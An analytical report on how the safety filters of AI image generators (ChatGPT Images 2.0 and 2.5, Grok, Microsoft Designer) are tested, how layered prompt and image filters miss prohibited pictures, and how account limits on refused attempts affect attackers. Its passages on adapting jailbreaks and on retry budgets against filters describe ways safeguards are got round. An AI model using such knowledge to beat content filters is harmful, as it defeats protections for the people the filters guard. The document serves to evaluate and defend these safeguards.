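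The outside testers could develop their own jailbreaks, so they had a chance to adapt to the safeguards. The published percentages come from a later automated test, which OpenAI built from thousands of the testers' conversations and used to run the safeguards again. Nobody could revise an attack after a refusal in that test, so the percentages measure performance against a fixed set of attacks, although skilled people wrote them.

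An image editor also has to check the photographs that users upload, and Grok failed mainly at this step. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image tool, the tool refused all edits to realistic pictures of children, which it identified with a classifier. The classifier recognised 97% of 1,113 such pictures. OpenAI had set it to treat doubtful cases as children, so about one in five of the pictures it labelled as children showed something else. The tool would therefore have refused many adults' edits to their own photographs.

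The April 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 is the most informative because OpenAI tested each layer on the same prohibited images. It tested a standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before generating an image.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Prohibited pictures among them | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image filter | 87.3% | 76.9% |
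| Caught by the prompt filter | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

The prohibited pictures that the filters missed made up similar shares of everything generated in the two modes, 0.9% and 0.8%. OpenAI had trained the thinking mode to turn prohibited requests into safe pictures, so it drew far fewer prohibited ones, but the filters caught a smaller share of those. A plausible reason is that the remaining requests were subtle ones that neither the model nor the filters recognised. Judged only by the filters' catch rates, thinking mode would seem much less safe than the other mode.

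These figures also test whether the layers fail independently, on a larger sample than the 44 pictures in Choi and colleagues' study. In standard mode, the image filter missed 12.7% of the prohibited pictures and the prompt filter missed 22.8%. If the misses were unrelated, about 20 of the 685 pictures would have got past both filters, but 27 did. In thinking mode, the expected number is 56 and the observed number is 58. On these prompts, multiplying the two miss rates slightly underestimates how often both filters fail, at least in standard mode. An attacker who tunes prompts to beat both filters could make the gap much larger.

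For ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, OpenAI compared the new models with Images 2.0 on the same set of prompts. Prohibited pictures would have reached the user in 1.09% of tests with the main new model and 1.41% with the faster one, against 1.64% for Images 2.0. OpenAI found that none of these differences was statistically significant. In the extremism category, the rate fell from 2.56% to zero, but these percentages would fit a sample of 39 prompts, so the improvement may be a difference of one picture.

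Neither of the 2026 cards describes testers who revised their prompts after a refusal, so the results say little about recursive rewriting.

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) tests Google's image model Nano Banana Pro and six other models under the same protocol, which includes adversarial and multilingual tests, and finds that safety differs sharply across the group. Choi and colleagues had already obtained most of their political pictures from Nano Banana Pro with plain English requests. Independent tests like these measure the whole service, so they can't show which of Google's layers failed.

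### Why outsiders can rarely credit an update

If a researcher sends the same 100 prohibited requests to a service in March and again in May, and the successes fall from 40 to 20, the company may have updated a filter. It may also have replaced the image model, changed the chat model that passes requests to it, rewritten its rules, or restricted the researcher's country or type of account. In each case, the researcher would see only more refusals or more harmless pictures. Choi and colleagues' attack succeeded at different rates on three GPT versions that used the same image model, but their results can't show which other component caused the difference.

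The components change often. OpenAI published the Images 2.0 card on 21 April 2026 and released Images 2.5 on 8 September. CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026) dates the next version to 4 November, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a card for it. A research team that began testing Images 2.0 in the summer could easily have finished after OpenAI had replaced it twice.

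OpenAI's filters changed over the same period. For Images 2.0, OpenAI describes the check that runs before the image system as a set of classifiers. For Images 2.5, it describes policy checks by a language model and adds a combined analysis of uploaded pictures and prompts. It also says it continuously improves its safety model with new training, but the cards don't date the individual changes.

Even OpenAI's own comparison only partly separates the effect of the model from that of the filters. The share of blocked requests fell from 23.1% for Images 2.0 to 21.9% for the main 2.5 model, but this doesn't necessarily mean the filter became weaker. If every blocked request would otherwise have produced a prohibited picture, the share of requests that would produce one without blocking fell from 24.7% to 23.0%, while the share of those requests that the safeguards caught rose from 93.4% to 95.3%.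 The drop in such requests alone would have lowered the rate of prohibited pictures that got past the safeguards from 1.64% to about 1.52% of requests, and the higher catch rate alone would have lowered it to about 1.17%.

On that assumption, most of the apparent improvement came from the safeguards. Outsiders can't check the assumption because they never see the pictures behind the refusals. The whole improvement could still be due to chance.

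Figures from different cards are even harder to compare. In April, OpenAI's results for Images 2.0 implied that 0.9% of test pictures were prohibited and undetected. In September, OpenAI reported 1.64% for the same product. The increase could be due to a worse product, a different set of prompts, or a different judge.

Developers who use the API can keep the model version fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* page dates the model's default version 8 September 2026, but this date doesn't identify the filters around the model. In *Moderation over-refusals on gpt-image-2 with moderation:low*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complains that the API rejected requests that always succeeded in ChatGPT. The developer suspected either stricter filtering or a model that was making bad pictures, but couldn't tell which.

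The European Commission has ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to Quartz. If those documents include dated versions of the filters and test results for each version, investigators could use them to work out what the January changes did.

### Reporting a weakness

Before writing to the FTC, Jones reported his findings inside Microsoft in December 2023. The company acknowledged his concerns and referred him to OpenAI, according to Stuff. After hearing nothing back, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend DALL·E 3. He also alleged that Microsoft's lawyers had blocked his attempts to warn the public, according to Kowatek's technology blog post, *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*.

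Microsoft changed the filter about three months after the internal report and two days after the public letters. It may already have been working on the update, but the timing suggests that publicity sped it up. The referral to OpenAI points to a problem with products built on another company's model, since each company can see a fault as the other's responsibility. Microsoft could change which prompts Designer accepted without waiting for OpenAI to change DALL·E 3.

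On the day of X's announcement, Musk asked his followers whether anyone could break Grok's image moderation. An open challenge can attract more testers than a private reporting channel, and those testers will adapt their attacks. But it also lets people who want to use a successful method see it before the company has fixed anything.

### Suspensions and limits on tries

The clearest account rule in OpenAI's cards covers known images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI rejects any upload that matches one, reports it to the US clearing house for such material and bans the account. For biological misuse, software and human reviewers look for patterns over time, and OpenAI sometimes suspends the offending accounts. Microsoft warned Designer users that they could lose access after several violations. X warned in early January that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences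 (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). X's restriction to subscribers also served partly as account enforcement, because people who have given their payment card details are easier to identify.

None of these statements gives the number of refusals that leads to a suspension, or a limit on how many refused requests a user may resend. The companies have a reason to keep these numbers private, since an attacker who knew the limit could stop just short of it. Without them, though, researchers can't set a realistic query budget for their tests.

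A limit on refused attempts could protect a service more than a moderate improvement in its filter. In the earlier example, an update halved the chance of success per try from 2% to 1%, but an attacker with 100 tries still had a 63.4% chance of success. Suspending the account after five refusals would lower that chance to 9.6%, even with the original filter. An attacker with ten accounts would get back to about 64%, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the service can link accounts or make new ones hard to get. This is why research on query histories has turned to linking accounts.

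The five refusals would also have to fall within a short period. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, someone who makes 1,000 legitimate requests in a year will get about five wrongful refusals, so a lifetime limit would suspend many of the service's most frequent customers.
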